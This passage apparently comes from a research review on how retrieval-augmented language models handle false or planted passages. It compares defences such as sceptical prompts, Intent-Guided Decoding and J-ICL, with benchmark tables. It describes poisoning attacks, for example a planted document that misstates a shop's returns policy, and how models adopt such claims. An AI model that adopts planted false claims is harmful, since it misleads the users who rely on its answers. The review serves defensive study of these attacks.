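| Method | TruthfulQA score | Followed the edited facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 82.5% |
| ITI | 54.7% | 65.7% |
| DoLa | 60.8% | 62.5% |
| ICD | 69.1% | 60.5% |
| TruthX | 73.9% | 26.5% |

Methods that improved TruthfulQA scores more also made the model follow the edited facts less. ITI had a particularly poor trade-off, lowering context faithfulness by 17 points for almost no gain in accuracy. The largest fall in context faithfulness is given as 69.7% in the abstract but 67.9% in the main results, for TruthX. The 67.9% is relative to the starting score and equals a fall of 56 percentage points. The decreases listed for other methods are sometimes relative and sometimes in points, so the scores themselves are better for comparing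 methods.

Only some of the drop in scores reflects resistance to false claims. Some answers ignored or denied the edits, but others failed because the model did not follow the required format. Bi and colleagues found that the methods made tokens for the model's original answer more likely and tokens for the new fact less likely, so at least part of the drop reflects greater reliance on memory. Because the test used only false edits, it can't measure how much the methods reduce adoption of true ones, though a method that ignores whether an edit is true should reduce both.

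### What a sceptical prompt costs

The easiest way to try to lower false adoption alone is to put a warning in the prompt. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested five models on the same passages under two instructions. One was to answer strictly from the passage, and the other was to put the correct answer first, with a warning that the passage might mislead.

When the passages were true, the warning changed average accuracy across three question sets by less than one point for four of the models and lowered it by three points for Mistral-7B. With CounterFact's false passages, models under the strict instruction gave the passage's answer at least 96% of the time. Under the warning, they gave the right answer between 10% and 46% of the time. The warning therefore improved resistance to false passages with little loss of accuracy on true ones, as it did in the tests by Huang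 and colleagues.

Even with the warning, misleading passages left the models much less accurate than they were without a passage. Qwen2.5-14B answered 92.8% of the CounterFact questions correctly without a passage, but only 36.0% with a misleading passage and the warning. Although the model needed to resist these passages, it had to rely on the ones in SQuAD, where the questions are about particular paragraphs. There, the passage raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 94.2%.

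### Choosing a direction for each answer

Jin and colleagues proposed Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD) to do this. It compares the model's probabilities under the user's own prompt, a prompt that tells it to follow the passage and three prompts that ask it to answer from memory. The adjusted probability of each next token is proportional to

p_user × (p_passage / p_memory)^λ

This resembles context-aware decoding, except that λ can be negative. A positive λ pushes the answer towards the passage, and a negative λ towards memory. When the two sources agree, λ is close to zero. When they disagree, its sign depends on the user's instruction and on which source gives the more confident prediction. The system skips this step and returns the answer from memory only if the memory prompts agree with one another and strongly favour that answer, and the user's prompt does not favour the passage's answer.

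The table gives accuracy under the sceptical instruction, with and without IGD. Each figure is an average over three question sets, calculated from the published scores. The last column shows the models' accuracy on the questions from the false-passage sets when given no passage.

| Model | True passages, prompt only | True passages, IGD | False passages, prompt only | False passages, IGD | No passage |
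|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | 82.3% | 17.3% | 65.7% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.2% | 81.4% | 30.0% | 73.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.7% | 79.7% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 66.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.9% | 69.1% | 13.4% | 42.6% | 60.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.3% | 77.3% | 32.5% | 56.9% | 61.1% |

Every model gained at least 23 points with false passages and lost less than 5 with true ones. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 36.0% to 89.4% on CounterFact, while its SQuAD accuracy fell from 94.2% to 87.8%. Across the false-passage tests, the share of answers that repeated the misleading claim, which is the closest figure to an attack success rate, fell from 57.9% to 22.5%. This is good evidence that developers can make models much less likely to adopt false claims without losing most of the benefit of retrieval.

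Some trade-off remains. On Qwen2.5-14B, a simpler version of IGD that used only one memory prompt scored 85.5% with true passages and 54.5% with false ones. Compared with the prompt alone, it gained about 24 points with false passages and lost less than one point with true ones. The full version gained another 19 points with false passages but lost four more with true ones. Stronger settings for λ continued the pattern, so each further gain in resistance to false passages means losing more accuracy on true ones.

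A simpler rule that compared the model's confidence with and without the passage scored even higher than IGD on one set of false passages with Qwen3-32B (77.5% against 71.5%). But it reduced accuracy on SQuAD to 41.8%, from 90.4% with the prompt alone.

IGD protects only what the model can recall, and it needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full. IGD is also designed to follow the user's instruction. When the user asked for answers strictly from the passage, IGD raised Qwen2.5-14B's adoption of false answers on one question set from 63% to 81%. A company that deployed IGD with a strict prompt would therefore be more exposed to poisoning than without it.

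### When resistance costs as much as it gains

Context-Driven Decomposition is an attempt at something similar using only a prompt. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash state the passage's answer and its own, compare them, identify the claim behind any conflict and choose a final answer. They tested it on 2,250 questions, each with a clean passage and an altered one.

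| Method | Clean passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| Context-Driven Decomposition | 67.2% | 78.1% |

It gained 15 points with altered passages and lost 18 with clean ones. The methods tied at about 72% on the paper's combined measure, the harmonic mean of the two scores. A simpler instruction to override the passage when it conflicted with established facts reached 73.5% with altered passages. So most of the gain may come from telling the model to check for conflicts, though this figure does not measure how much the instruction lowers the score with clean passages.

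These altered passages were probably less misleading than most poisoned text. Gemini answered 44.7% of the questions correctly without a passage and 63.0% with an altered one, so the passages must often have helped. Chen and colleagues also tested a harsher case, in which the only passage asserted a common misconception. Ordinary RAG answered correctly 15% of the time, and Context-Driven Decomposition 62%.

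If a method loses C points on true passages and gains G on false ones, it improves average accuracy when the share of false passages is above

C / (C + G)

The threshold is about 54% for Context-Driven Decomposition and between 5% and 15% for IGD, depending on the model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different passages and IGD's baseline already included a warning. These thresholds also weight all errors equally. If an attacker's answer does h times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold becomes C / (C + hG). When h is 10, the threshold falls to about 10% for Context-Driven Decomposition and about 1% for IGD with Qwen2.5-14B.

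*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different trade-off. Existing methods for increasing deference made models ignore the passage less often but misread it more often. On altered SQuAD passages, errors caused by trusting memory fell from 16.4% to 9% with one decoding method, while errors caused by picking out the wrong part of the text rose from 7.1% to 16.4%.

Their alternative has the model write down the facts it associates with the question, find the parts of the passage closest to those facts and reason about any differences. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6% on unaltered SQuAD passages and from 69.5% to 86.3% on altered ones. But the altered-passage test appears to count the passage's answer as correct. If so, the second gain means the model adopted false claims more often. The method reduces misreading, but these results are not evidence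 that a model can resist false claims.

### Learning from misleading examples

Models also follow context when they learn a pattern from worked examples in the prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *When Context Misleads*, built FAKECONTEXT-BENCH to test whether they do so when the pattern is false. It has 3,500 questions based on 700 false theories in subjects such as physics, history and statistics. Under one theory, the force on an object depends on its final speed instead of its change in speed. After three worked examples, the model must calculate the actual force on a real object. The theory gives 24 newtons, but the right answer is 8.

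The main score, the Reality Rate, is the share of right answers among those that match either the truth or the false theory. Like the memorization ratio, it leaves out answers that match neither. The table gives the results for current models.

| Model | Right answer | False theory's answer | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
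| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 13.6% |

The benchmark tests misleading examples rather than retrieved documents, so these are not poisoning results. Most of the effect comes from the examples. Removing them from the prompts of Qwen3 base models raised the Reality Rate by 30 points on average, compared with 8 for removing only the statement of the theory. A planted passage usually makes a claim without such examples. Some models may also have treated the examples as a request to continue the pattern, even though the question was about the real world.

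As the Qwen3 base models increased in size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, their score on a general test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while their Reality Rate, which measures resistance to misleading context, fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Nearly all of that fall came at the largest size, since the rate was still 27.5% at 8 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that larger models in this family were not more resistant, but weaker evidence that resistance declined steadily with size.

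The training experiments are more useful for the causal question because they all start from the same model. Two existing methods, MetaICL and Symbol Tuning, train a model to apply whatever rule the examples follow. A new method, J-ICL, adds cases in which the rule does not apply and the model should give the true answer.

| Model and training | Learning from examples | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|
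| Qwen3-14B, base | 72.3% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, Symbol Tuning | 77.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, J-ICL | 78.4% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 64.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaICL | 68.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, J-ICL | 69.3% | 43.3% |

Training only on rules that apply made these models better at learning from examples but much easier to mislead. J-ICL improved both scores on three of the four models and left the Reality Rate of the fourth, Qwen3-4B, almost unchanged. When Li and colleagues removed the cases with inapplicable rules from Qwen3-8B's training, the model's Reality Rate fell from 34.0% to 17.3%, while its score for learning from examples dropped by less than two points. So the trade-off came largely from what the training rewarded.

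This may not carry over to poisoning. The benchmark's prompts contain clues that a rule is someone's personal theory or an unsupported revision, whereas an attacker would present a false claim as established fact. And the J-ICL version of Qwen3-14B still gave the false theory's answer 55% of the time.

### A law or a limit of present methods?

For facts that a model knows, the trade-off looks like a limit of current methods rather than a strict law. IGD and J-ICL both reduced the influence of false context while keeping most or all of the benefit of true context. Among the *ClashEval* models, false adoption also differed widely at the same level of useful adoption.

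For facts that a model cannot check, the trade-off is nearly unavoidable. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant how long they have to return a product. The genuine document gives 30 days and a planted one gives 60. If the two are equally plausible and look alike, and the model has no other information, any rule it applies will treat them the same way, so its useful and false adoption rates must be equal. Training can only raise or lower both rates together.

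Extra information can help the model choose between conflicting documents, such as a record of who wrote each one, a second source or an older version of the policy. The system has to supply this information because the model's weights do not contain it. For the same reason, a model's ability to resist false passages about well-known facts gives a real system only limited protection. An attacker who finds that a model rejects false claims about capital cities can target the shop's returns policy instead.

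### When to prefer deference

Without a planted passage, the choice depends on whether the passages or the model's memory are right more often. If a share e of the relevant passages is wrong and the model alone is right on a share m of the questions, always following the passages gives higher accuracy than always answering from memory when

1 − e > m

For private facts, m is close to zero, so deferring to the passages is better even when the collection is unreliable. The same is often true of recent events. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, three small models correctly answered 28% to 41% of questions about current news without passages and 52% to 79% with them, even though some passages were irrelevant. A model that always kept its original answer would be safe from poisoned passages on these questions, but it would be of little use.

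A model should also defer when someone asks what a document says. A lawyer who asks for the notice period in a contract needs the figure in that contract, even if it is unusual. The answer should attribute the figure to the document, so the reader does not assume it was independently checked.

The table applies this reasoning to common uses. The recommendations are judgements drawn from the evidence above, not the results of a trial.

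| Use | Better default | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own policies and records | Follow the passage | Control who can edit the collection |
| Recent public events | Follow the passage | Ask for a second, independent source |
| The contents of a particular document | Follow the passage | Attribute the claim to the document |
| Settled public facts, searched on the open web | Question the passage | Compare it with the model's closed-book answer |
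| Medical doses and other high-stakes facts | Follow neither alone | Show the conflict and refer it to a person |

Recent events are the hardest case because an attacker can present a lie as news. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, false claims presented as updates succeeded against GPT-5.5 about twice as often as plain false statements. The model's memory is not a safe fallback for high-stakes facts either. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered a question about olanzapine dosing incorrectly when it had no retrieved passage to consult.

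Many assistants handle several of these uses, so a single setting will be wrong for some questions. A developer can vary the instruction by collection, with a strict prompt for internal documents that few people can edit and a sceptical one for web pages.
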